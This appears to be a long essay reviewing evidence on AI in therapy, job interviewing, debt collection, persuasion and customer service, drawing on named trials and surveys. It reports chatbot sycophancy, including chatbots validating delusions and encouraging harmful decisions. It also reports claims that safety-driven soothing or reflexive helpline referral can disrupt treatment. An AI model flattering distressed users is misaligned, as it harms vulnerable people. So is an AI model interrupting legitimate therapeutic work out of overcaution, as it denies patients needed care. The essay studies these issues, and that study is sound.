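### Do patients get better?

High ratings for a reply don't show that it relieves depression. In March 2025, Dartmouth College researchers published the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, which dates from 2024 or earlier. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that they randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

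Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Users spent about six hours with the app and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a therapist.

These percentages overstate the app's effect, because people on waiting lists often improve too. After eight weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and by 4.22 in the control group. The difference attributable to the app is 3.71 points, a useful gain but less than half of the Therabot group's total fall.

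Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list also does not show that it can substitute for a therapist. Suppose patients improve by 4 points with no treatment, 8 with a chatbot and 12 with a therapist. The chatbot beats the waiting list, but a clinic that switched to it would lose half the benefit of treatment. The trial would have the same result if patients improved by only 6 points with a therapist, in which case the clinic would gain by switching. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, calls the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy, but he is comparing them with results from other patients in other studies, and volunteers for a chatbot trial may be unusually open to chatbots.

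Almost three quarters of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment. Dartmouth estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For most of these people, the chatbot would not replace any existing treatment, and it could spread widely without taking work from therapists.

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, made the missing comparison between AI and human therapists for one part of the job, giving written feedback. Most of the 263 participants, all with social anxiety, took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. About once a week, one group received feedback on their exercises from a therapist and another from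 an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 for most of the trial. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and never changed one. The researchers misled half of each feedback group about who had written the messages. A third group took the course without feedback, and a fourth waited.

The table compares scores on a 68-point anxiety scale at the end of the course. A negative difference means the first group was less anxious.

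| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment against waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |
| AI feedback against human feedback | +1.15 | −3.62 to +5.91 |
| Told "AI" against told "human" | −0.73 | −5.52 to +4.06 |
| Any feedback against no feedback | +0.96 | −4.69 to +6.60 |

In the trial reported in Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), anxiety fell on average almost as much with AI feedback as with human feedback, but it was too small a trial to establish that the two are similarly effective. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI feedback would count as no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points. They couldn't, because the interval around the estimated difference reached 5.91 points. They had planned for 480 participants, and only 96 of the 176 people due to receive feedback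 completed the final questionnaire.

The last row of the table shows that people who got no feedback did about as well as those who got it. The AI may have matched the therapists because most of the benefit came from the course and the feedback added little. Ten of the 13 therapists were also students in their final term of clinical training. The trial therefore provides little evidence about replacing an experienced therapist with a machine in face-to-face sessions, but it suggests that some patients need less contact with a therapist than clinics now provide.

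The label had no detectable effect on anxiety either. Before the course, 74% of people had rated human feedback as more credible. If larger trials confirm the result, knowing that a machine is helping would lower people's opinion of the help without making it less effective. However, the deception only partly worked, because most participants who got AI feedback under a human label suspected by the end that it came from a machine.

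The evidence from trials remains thin overall. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review that found modest reductions in depressive symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI caused them.

### Long relationships

Most empathy experiments last for one message or a few minutes, while a counsellor may see the same client for a year. If models rely on a template, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests, phrases that comfort someone once could sound hollow by the fiftieth message.

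The trials provide a partial answer. Therabot's users often started conversations themselves, particularly in the middle of the night. In Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, participants increasingly felt over the weeks that they worked well with whoever wrote their feedback, and neither the actual source nor the stated one made a detectable difference to that feeling. But a few weeks is a short time in therapy, and these questionnaires record only the client's side of the relationship. They don't measure whether the model would notice that a client is avoiding a subject she raised months earlier.

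### Flattery

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A man who complains that his wife nags him about his drinking may feel deeply understood by a chatbot that agrees with him, but a good counsellor would at some point ask how much he drinks.

The empathy experiments can't distinguish such flattery from good support, because participants report how they feel right after reading a reply. In a follow-up to their experiment, Yin and colleagues found that the AI offered more emotional support than people did and limited its practical suggestions. That probably helped people feel heard, but some may have needed more suggestions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, chatbots have in extreme cases validated delusions and encouraged harmful decisions.

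SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in which Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others catalogued 22 types of mental-health harm from chatbots across 119 papers. They concluded that it is still unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users.

Developers can reply that flattery comes from training and instructions, which they can change. They can also limit what the model decides. In the Swedish trial, the exercises, including the frightening ones, came from a manual written by people, and the model only commented on them. Participants who received AI feedback reported about as many unpleasant effects, such as temporary anxiety, as those who received human feedback. This suggests that the model didn't simply talk them out of facing their fears.

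Making a model more cautious may not help and, as the title of *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) suggests, could harm patients. This could happen, for example, in exposure therapy for trauma, where the patient has to stay with a painful memory. A model trained to soothe distress or suggest a helpline whenever distress appears would interrupt the treatment just as it starts to work.

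### Missed crises

The most serious objection concerns people at risk of suicide or losing touch with reality. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude the people at greatest risk. The Swedish trial, for instance, excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. Good average results in such studies are weak evidence of how chatbots would affect patients for whom a mistake could be fatal.

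When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it offered users a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. Staff read its conversations afterwards. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and contacted users another 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The average user sent 260 messages, so there was roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* repeated the warning about people in crisis.

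Defenders of chatbots reply that human therapists miss crises too, and that many crises happen while therapists are asleep. A chatbot that reads every message at any hour could plausibly catch some crises that a weekly appointment would miss, but none of these trials compares how many chatbots and therapists miss.

Better detection wouldn't remove the need for staff. A service might have 100,000 conversations a week, 100 of which involve someone in danger. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would miss five people and raise 1,094 alarms, 999 of them false. Staff would have to answer every alarm quickly and know what to do about the 95 real ones.

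### The rest of a counsellor's or carer's job

To do a counsellor's whole job, a model would have to work out what is wrong, often with a client who describes it badly or hides it, then choose a treatment and change course if it fails. Current systems seem weaker at this than at sounding kind. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale normally used for human therapists, and that the chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. Economists in 2013 would have expected a machine to master the techniques long before it could sound empathic.

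The model would also need to remember a client accurately for months, disagree with her when necessary, and notice what she leaves out. If she stopped replying, it would have to judge whether she had recovered or was in danger, and be able to send someone to check on her. A clinic would have to be willing to take responsibility for the model's decisions, and the law would have to allow it.

AI is much closer to taking over some parts of a therapist's job. Therapists on courses like the Swedish one typically spend about 20 minutes a week writing feedback to each patient, so a therapist with 60 patients spends 20 hours a week on it. If she only had to check a model's drafts, she could take on many more patients, or her clinic could employ fewer therapists.

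AI is further from being able to do a home carer's work. A carer helps her client wash, and notices that the milk in his fridge is a week old and that he is still in the shirt he wore on Monday. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, can keep him company and prompt him to ring his daughter. It can't help him wash, but an employer who pays by the hour might still use it to justify shortening the carer's visits.

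## Interviewing people and getting them to act

Recruiters, survey interviewers, fundraisers and debt collectors talk to people to get something from them, usually information or money, whereas counsellors talk to people mainly to help them. Two large field experiments have tested AI voice systems on this kind of persuasive or information-gathering work. A voice agent that interviewed job applicants did at least as well as human recruiters, but AI callers that pressed late borrowers for payment did much worse than human collectors.

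### 70,000 applications for call-centre jobs

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a recruiter. The rest could choose, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI.

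The voice agent transcribed the applicant's speech, used a language model to generate a reply, and converted the reply to speech. It used the same guide as the recruiters, which listed up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to work changing shifts, and it could ask follow-up questions. Each AI call began with a notice that the interviewer was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, and decided whether to offer a job.

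| Share of all applicants who | Recruiter interview | AI interview | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These figures come from the 2025 version. In the July 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report 12% more offers, and add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. A review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), gives the newer retention figure as 18%. In a survey, 61% of the firm's own recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and 48% had predicted lower retention.

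The gains are modest in absolute terms. Per 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people in work a month later. The retention gain came from more people starting jobs, since about 82% of those who started were still there after a month, whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. This is still a good result for the AI, because if recruiters had lowered their standards after AI interviews, one would expect the extra recruits to drop out sooner.

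### Why AI interviews led to more offers

The voice agent covered more of the interview guide than the recruiters did. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, and the median was nine topics for the agent and five for the recruiters. Coverage matters because an applicant with three years of call-centre experience looks no better than a beginner if nobody asks about it.

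Consistency also matters, because when many recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the difference between two applicants' interviews comes from the recruiters. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that the agent kept the structure much the same for everyone but adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. If they are right, AI should help most where many employees conduct the same interview, and least where one experienced manager interviews every candidate.

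However, some of the gap in coverage arises because the recruiters were more likely to end an interview early when the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the job. They did this in about a quarter of their interviews, compared with about 7% for the voice agent. Stopping early saves time, but the recruiters may also have dismissed some people who would have proved suitable in a longer conversation.

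The extra offers may also have come from more lenient judging. In the human condition, the recruiter who conducted the interview also judged it. In the AI condition, the recruiter judged an interview she had not taken part in, and she may have been easier on a weak applicant who had not just taken up ten minutes of her time. Recruiters did score AI interviews slightly higher, at 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, entirely because they gave fewer of the lowest scores. To separate better interviewing from more lenient judging, the firm would have needed a group of applicants whom one recruiter interviewed and another assessed.

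The recruiters also relied less on the AI interviews than on their own. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when recruiters had done the interview themselves, and by 7.1 points when the AI had done it. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

### What the AI left to recruiters

The voice agent replaced recruiters in the interview, but recruiters still made the decision, which created a new delay. Among successful applicants who had applied remotely, the median time from first interview contact to decision was 6.7 days with an AI interview and 2.6 days with a human one. The AI could call applicants at any hour, but a recruiter still had to find time to review the results. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without.

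Technical faults spoiled 7% of the AI interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine. Applicants who answered a survey found the AI less natural than a recruiter, but they were about equally willing to recommend the firm after either kind of interview. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI and 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it.

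The experiment's interviews were short, structured and for entry-level jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the experiment. A company hiring a finance director also has to persuade the candidate to take the job, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether AI can do that.

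Length may also matter. The median AI interview in the Philippines took just under ten minutes. The AI interview in *Better Together* (2025) took 30 to 40 minutes, and only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed it. People who finish such an interview probably want the job more than those who don't, so a firm that compared them with ordinary applicants would mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of the AI. One experiment in *Better Together* avoids this problem by keeping the pool of candidates the same and varying only whether the recruiter sees the AI's report.

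Market researchers have a similar use for AI interviewers. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) included 139 interviews led by an AI, 154 with fixed questions, and only 24 led by a professional moderator, who cost about $150 per half-hour interview. The researchers recruited the human-moderated group separately, so the study is better suited to measuring what an AI's follow-up questions add to a questionnaire than to ranking the AI against a moderator. At $150 an interview, most companies that want hundreds of responses presumably send out a form. In those cases, an AI interviewer would often replace the form without taking work from a moderator.

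Some employers remove the interviewer altogether. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes how asynchronous interviews are replacing face-to-face ones. Applicants submit their answers through an online platform without talking to anyone. A recruiter could therefore lose her job even if no machine can match her conversation.

### Calling people who owe money

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a large Chinese online lender that has used AI callers since 2018. The data cover borrowers who fell behind on payments between April 2021 and late 2022, so the callers predate ChatGPT and were much cruder than today's voice agents. The software recognised the borrower's speech, sorted each answer into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and replied from a script in an obviously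 synthetic voice. If a borrower shouted or said something that fitted no category, the software went to its closing words. Human callers also had templates but could depart from them.

To compare the two, the researchers calculated the share of each overdue payment that the lender had recovered by a given day. They discounted later repayments at 24% a year, roughly the interest rate on the lender's loans. If *B* is the amount overdue on day 2 after the due date and *p*ₜ is the repayment on day *t*, the share recovered by day *T* is the sum of *p*ₜ / (1 + 0.24/365)^(*t* − 2) from day 2 to day *T*, divided by *B*.

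The lender's own rules created a natural experiment. When a borrower fell behind for at least the second time and owed no more than 300 yuan (about $42) in principal, the lender almost always left the case to AI callers permanently. If the borrower owed more, a person took over by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably very similar to someone who owes 301, so if repayments jump at the threshold, the likely reason is the caller. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Its results apply only to debts near the threshold, which are very small.

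The lender also ran a randomised test on larger debts. Each month it took a random 10% of new cases and split them in half. People called one half from the start. AI callers handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and then people took over. Choi and colleagues analysed the borrowers who were late for the second time.

| Days after the due date | AI shortfall, small debts left with AI (percentage points) | AI shortfall, AI for four days and then people (percentage points) |
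|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

For small debts, the gap between the AI and human callers narrowed after the first month, perhaps because the AI kept calling almost twice a day for a year while the humans called less often. The early shortfall of 4 points is probably an underestimate, because AI callers also handled some debts just above the threshold in the first few days.

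The AI's long-run shortfall also depended on the borrower's credit score. It was only about 2 points among borrowers with the best scores and larger among those with the worst. A borrower who forgot to pay may only need a reminder, which a simple machine can give, but a persuasive collector can make a difference when someone can't pay every bill and has to decide whom to pay first.

In the randomised test, the AI's shortfall reached 12 points on day 5, then shrank quickly once people took over, but never quite disappeared. Borrowers first called by an AI were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the one due a year later. Four days of AI calls seem to have done small but lasting damage to the lender's relationship with its customers.

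Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak first call does the same lasting damage. Borrowers first called at a weekend or by an inexperienced employee also paid less at first, but they caught up within days or, with the newest employees, soon afterwards. But those calls reduced first-day repayment by only 1 to 1.5 points, compared with 9 for the AI. A human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done just as much lasting damage.

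### Promises to a machine

A debt collector who can't get the money immediately tries to get a promise to pay. About 44% of borrowers who answered an AI's call made that promise, 21 percentage points fewer than with a human caller. Those who promised the AI were also 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the same day than those who promised a person.

Staff could record a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay on the day of the call. This difference probably exaggerates the gap in the number of promises, but it can't explain why fewer people kept the promises they made to the AI.

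Promises made to a person also seemed to matter more than promises made to the AI. Among borrowers who spoke to a human caller, those who promised to pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. For the AI, the difference was only 13 points. Much of this may be because people who already intend to pay readily promise to. But if the AI had secured promises only from the most willing borrowers, we would expect them to keep their promises more often than borrowers who promised a person.

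Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel they owe a machine no moral duties, and that breaking a promise is less unpleasant when no person witnesses it. Their evidence is consistent with this, but there are other explanations for the AI's poor results:

- Human callers phoned more often, making 29% more calls on the first day. The researchers estimate that the longer gaps between the AI's calls explain about 1.7 of the 8.8 points by which it fell short that day.
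- Staff also put more pressure on borrowers by phoning their parents and colleagues. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall over the first four days was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it.
- The AI was bad at conversation. Its answered calls lasted 28 seconds on average, about half a minute less than comparable human calls. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it in the first ten seconds, so they did not simply reject it when they heard the synthetic voice.

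The last point makes the promises hard to interpret. A borrower whose wages are late might tell a human collector when she will be paid and agree to pay on that date. A script that demands payment by tonight may get her to promise it when she already knows she can't pay. She would break that promise even if she felt as bound to the machine as to a person.

The lender upgraded its AI callers five times, mainly to improve speech recognition and understanding. The most successful upgrades raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, which still left a wide gap between the AI and human callers. After people took over the calls, the lender recovered no more in total than before the upgrades, because the better AI had already collected from the easier borrowers and left the staff with harder ones.

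*Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) offers some evidence that human callers help. Late borrowers who spoke to a randomly assigned bank agent were more likely to settle their debts, and less likely to fall behind again, than those who spoke to nobody. Agents with more likeable voices were more effective, but this may not protect collectors' jobs, because a modern speech model can be given whatever voice customers like best.

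### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. The interviewer was a 2025 language model that could follow up on almost any answer, while the debt caller was a script from about 2021. The people they spoke to also had different interests. An applicant wants the job and so has good reason to answer fully, but a borrower would often prefer to end the call and keep the money for now.

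The third difference is that applicants were speaking to a person through the machine, because they knew a recruiter would listen to the interview and decide. The debt caller warned borrowers about late fees, credit records and further calls, and a borrower who broke a promise to it let down no particular person.

To find out which difference matters most, a lender would have to test modern voice agents against its human collectors on real debts. No such test seems to have appeared yet, and the newer research is on narrower questions.

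Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 people in Europe to read a phone conversation in which a debtor agreed on an instalment plan with either a human or an AI assistant. On most questions, the shares predicted by their statistical model were similar for the human and the AI. With the human, readers were slightly more likely to find the process fair (90% against 87%) and to feel understood (79% against 75%), but they trusted the information about equally. The largest difference favoured the AI, with 11% feeling stigmatised by it and 19% by the human.

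The study provides little evidence about who would pay, because the participants owed nothing and both scripts ended in an agreement. The human version also had longer waits and more pauses, so the scripts differed in more than the label. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company. Still, the finding on stigma is plausible and could matter in practice, because ashamed debtors may avoid a human collector's calls.

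The law may also prevent collectors from using all of a modern model's abilities. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a voice agent for debt calls in Thailand. The agent has to check that the debtor is on the line before it mentions the debt. It must also say who is calling and for which creditor, give the sum owed, and avoid wording that the law forbids. To ensure this, the developers let it speak only sentences from an approved catalogue. Such an agent may understand a debtor far better than the Chinese scripts did, but it can't improvise an argument. A lender that cares most about compliance may accept this limit and collect less.

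Even models with more freedom are weak at negotiation. A collector has to bargain over dates and instalments with debtors who react very differently to the same words. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces DebtBench, a test in which the debtors have varied personas, and reports that most models succeed in fewer than 75% of cases. This is consistent with ratings at Nubank, where customers placed the debt-management agent much further below human experts than any of the bank's other agents.

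### Changing opinions and getting signatures

Language models are much better at changing people's opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. Their studies used models from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 (2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

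The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. When 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI, they used more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

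The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

For this reason, the advantage may not carry over to the telephone. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and most people would interrupt or hang up before the end. A voice agent may therefore be only about as persuasive as a very good human speaker. That would still threaten many sales jobs, since few firms can staff their phones with people that persuasive.

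Getting someone to act is different from changing their mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real causes. After the chat, participants could go to a separate website and sign a petition with their name and email address. The AI's appeals raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

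The chats that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. There were too few data points to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques.

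Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. So in many cases the AI probably prompted people to do something they already approved of. This is similar to reminding reliable borrowers that a payment is late, which even the Chinese scripts did fairly well.

Signing a petition also requires very little of people. The effects looked smaller when researchers in the same experiments asked for more. Participants gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a small bonus. In a dull task where they could click up to 100 times to raise money, they made 2.3 extra clicks, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

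The best evidence that AI can persuade people to part with money is the final study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This counts against the general claim that only a person can persuade someone to make a sacrifice. However, the canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces. The result also may not apply to late borrowers, because learning what their money would do can persuade donors, but borrowers usually already know why they should pay.

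### Could a better model create an obligation?

If the Chinese AI callers failed because they were bad at conversation, a modern voice agent should close much of the gap. It could ask why a payment is late, remember that the borrower gets paid on Friday, and suggest a plan she can keep. Better conversation would help less if the callers failed because borrowers felt no duty to a machine.

Some laboratory evidence supports the second explanation. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes studies in which people were more willing to exploit machine partners than human ones, and felt less guilty about it. The review also distinguishes responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to return a favour, although the two usually go together between people. A voice agent might respond perfectly to everything a borrower says without making her feel that she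 owes it anything.

People do apply some social rules to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants what is socially appropriate in two economic games. In one, a player decides how to split a sum of money with another. In the other, the recipient can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. Participants judged an unfair split more harshly when it came from a language model acting for a person than when it came directly from a person. They also thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer when it came from a language model.

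This may be a problem for lenders. Borrowers might resent a harsh AI collector at least as much as a harsh human one, but feel less need to return the favor when it gives them an extra week. This is only a plausible guess, because the study measured what people consider appropriate, not what they would do with their own money.

Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 sales experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as successfully as proficient staff. When the call began with a notice that the caller was an AI, the success rate fell by 80%. The same kind of software made both sets of calls, so weak conversational skills can't explain the drop. The reaction may have softened since then as people have used more capable assistants. In the Philippines in 2025, only one in 20 applicants refused to continue after hearing a similar notice.

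If the penalty comes from knowing that the caller is an AI, an AI could in principle avoid it by sounding human, where the law allows that. But Choi and colleagues point out that once AI and human voices become indistinguishable, people may assume that every caller is a machine. Human collectors would then lose their advantage too, because a borrower who suspects that a human caller is software has no more reason to keep a promise to that person than to a machine.

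Firms could also make people feel obliged to a human employee, as the recruitment firm did unintentionally. A voice agent could call a borrower, agree on a payment date, and explain that a named employee will check on Friday whether the money has arrived. The borrower would then be making her promise to that employee. Nobody seems to have tested this on real debts. If it worked, it would protect few jobs, because one employee could check the promises from hundreds of calls a day.

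A lender may not need a promise to pay if borrowers agree, when they take out the loan, to automatic payments timed for the day after their wages arrive. Automatic payments don't help when a borrower's account is empty, which is when a good collector is most useful. But they remove the need for many of the calls to people who forgot to pay, and so for much of the routine work that now keeps collectors employed.

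## What customers say they want and what they choose

An AI service agent can only handle the requests that customers are willing to bring to it. Researchers can ask people what they would choose (stated preference) or observe what they actually choose (revealed preference). The two often differ for service by machines, with customers sometimes choosing the machine more often than they said they would and sometimes less often.

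### What surveys find

Gartner (2026), a research company that advises firms on customer service, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said their dealings with companies were easier when generative AI was used, yet 87% said it was essential that companies using it also let them reach a person. These answers are compatible, since a customer may be happy for a machine to change her delivery address and still want to be able to call a person if it enters the wrong one. But her answer doesn't show how often she would call or how long she would wait to get through, because she gives up nothing by asking for the option in a survey.

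Independent polls are less favourable to AI. Consumer Reports surveyed a representative sample of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025 for its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). Of those who had knowingly dealt with a financial company's service chatbot, 36% felt positive about it and 42% felt negative. Among all respondents, 35% would be comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem, compared with 62% for an AI that flags fraud and freezes the account. Better customer service was a top priority for 42%, but only 18% saw it as one of the main benefits of AI.

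Some people want a human even if the machine is better. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether they would rely on AI, a human or both to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a person. Just 3% chose AI alone, 14% a human alone, and 81% both. The result is hard to apply to a call centre because respondents could choose both. That is an obvious choice when it has no drawback, but a customer with a billing problem usually has to pick one or wait for the other.

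Companies that sell customer service produce many of the other surveys, and their findings tend to suit their products. AnswerConnect, an answering service that promotes contact with real people, surveyed 6,000 consumers in April 2026 and advised businesses to keep people at the centre. According to ITPro's *Your customers aren’t keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced*, a YouGov survey for the software firm Pega found that 68% of people lacked confidence in how businesses use generative AI with them. Qualtrics sells AI agents, so it gains if its *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* leads firms to conclude that they need better ones. Gartner also has an interest, since it sells advice on these decisions.

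Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty*, 59% preferred to start with AI, but 45% liked AI only if they could easily get to a person. These results can be consistent with surveys in which people prefer humans, because the same customer can say yes to both "Would you rather deal with a human?" and "Would you try the machine first?"

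People may also use machines less than they say they would. In Gartner's survey, 49% said they would have accepted help from a chatbot if there had been one, but only 7% had used one the last time they needed customer service. Gartner attributes the gap to earlier bad experiences. Some of the gap is presumably because many companies offered no chatbot or the customer never came across it.

Gartner also found that the same customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot. A general dislike of machines does not easily explain this difference. Customers may have expected the company's chatbot to be worse, or to be there mainly to keep them away from the company's staff.

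### Robots and couriers

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, runs delivery stations on university campuses where people can collect a parcel themselves or pay for a robot vehicle or a human courier to bring it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied 32 stations that offered both delivery services between January and November 2024. Most people collected their own parcels. Robots carried 57% of the 241,517 parcels sent out for delivery.

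Customers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when a parcel contained something private, such as condoms, lingerie or sex toys. In bad weather they were more likely to choose the courier, but only by 1.6 points, and that effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for each user's general preference. The paper also reports that customers preferred robots for expensive goods, but the estimated effect was small. Doubling a parcel's value raised the chance of choosing the robot by less than one point.

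Price mattered much more. Four stations changed their fees during the study, and the researchers compared each with stations that hadn't. One yuan is about 14 US cents.

| Change in fee | Change in the chance of choosing the robot |
|---|---|
| Courier: from 2 yuan to 1 | −27.2 points |
| Courier: from 1 yuan to free | −19.7 points |
| Robot: from 2.2 yuan to 2.8 | −1.3 points |
| Robot: from 1.5 yuan to 2.5 | −14.7 points |

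Each estimate comes from a single station, and the responses vary a lot. Still, a 14-cent change altered a large share of the choices at three of the four stations, so many of these customers evidently had no strong preference about who delivered their parcels.

Customers also tended to choose the delivery method they had used last. Compared with new customers, those who had last used the robot were about 25 points more likely to choose it, and those who had last used a courier were about 50 points less likely. Li and colleagues interpret this as habit. Some of the pattern must reflect preference, because a person who prefers robots will choose them twice even if the first delivery doesn't influence the second.

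The study shows that many people on Chinese campuses will give up a brief encounter with a courier. It provides little evidence about services that depend on conversation, since the robot only has to make the delivery.

### Choosing between a bot and an agent

For conversation, the main evidence so far comes from job applicants in the Philippines, 78% of whom chose an AI interviewer, and from a set of online experiments on customer service. In *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, Kagan, Hathaway and Dada gave participants incentives to choose between a chatbot and a live agent as they would with their own time at stake. If the chatbot failed, it passed the participant on to a human expert.

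Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes and solves the problem for 60% of customers, while the other 40% then need 10 more minutes with a live agent. Starting with the chatbot takes 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes on average. If going straight to a live agent takes 8 minutes, a customer who only wants to save time should start with the chatbot. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but less often than they would have if they only wanted to save time.

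Kagan and colleagues found that a key reason people underused the chatbot was gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a stage that may fail and send them on to another. They measured it in a version of the experiment that removed every sign of who or what was providing the service, so that participants chose between two channels that differed only in how the process worked. A human receptionist who could solve only 60% of problems would presumably put people off as well. They also found that a dislike of algorithms could add to the reluctance.

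Other experiments do find that customers are less satisfied with a service because a machine provides it. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes a study in which marketing researcher Noah Castelo and his team had participants complete transactions, such as booking a hotel, with humans or bots. The researchers told some participants that their chatbot was a human. People were less satisfied when they believed a bot had served them, even if it had done the job equally well. In one experiment, the team offset this dissatisfaction by making the bot much faster than a person.

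### A rule for the choice

The findings so far fit a simple rule. A customer weighs the chance that each option will solve her problem against the trouble of using it. She takes the AI if

*p*ᴬ × *V* − *W*ᴬ − *D* > *p*ᴴ × *V* − *W*ᴴ − *F*

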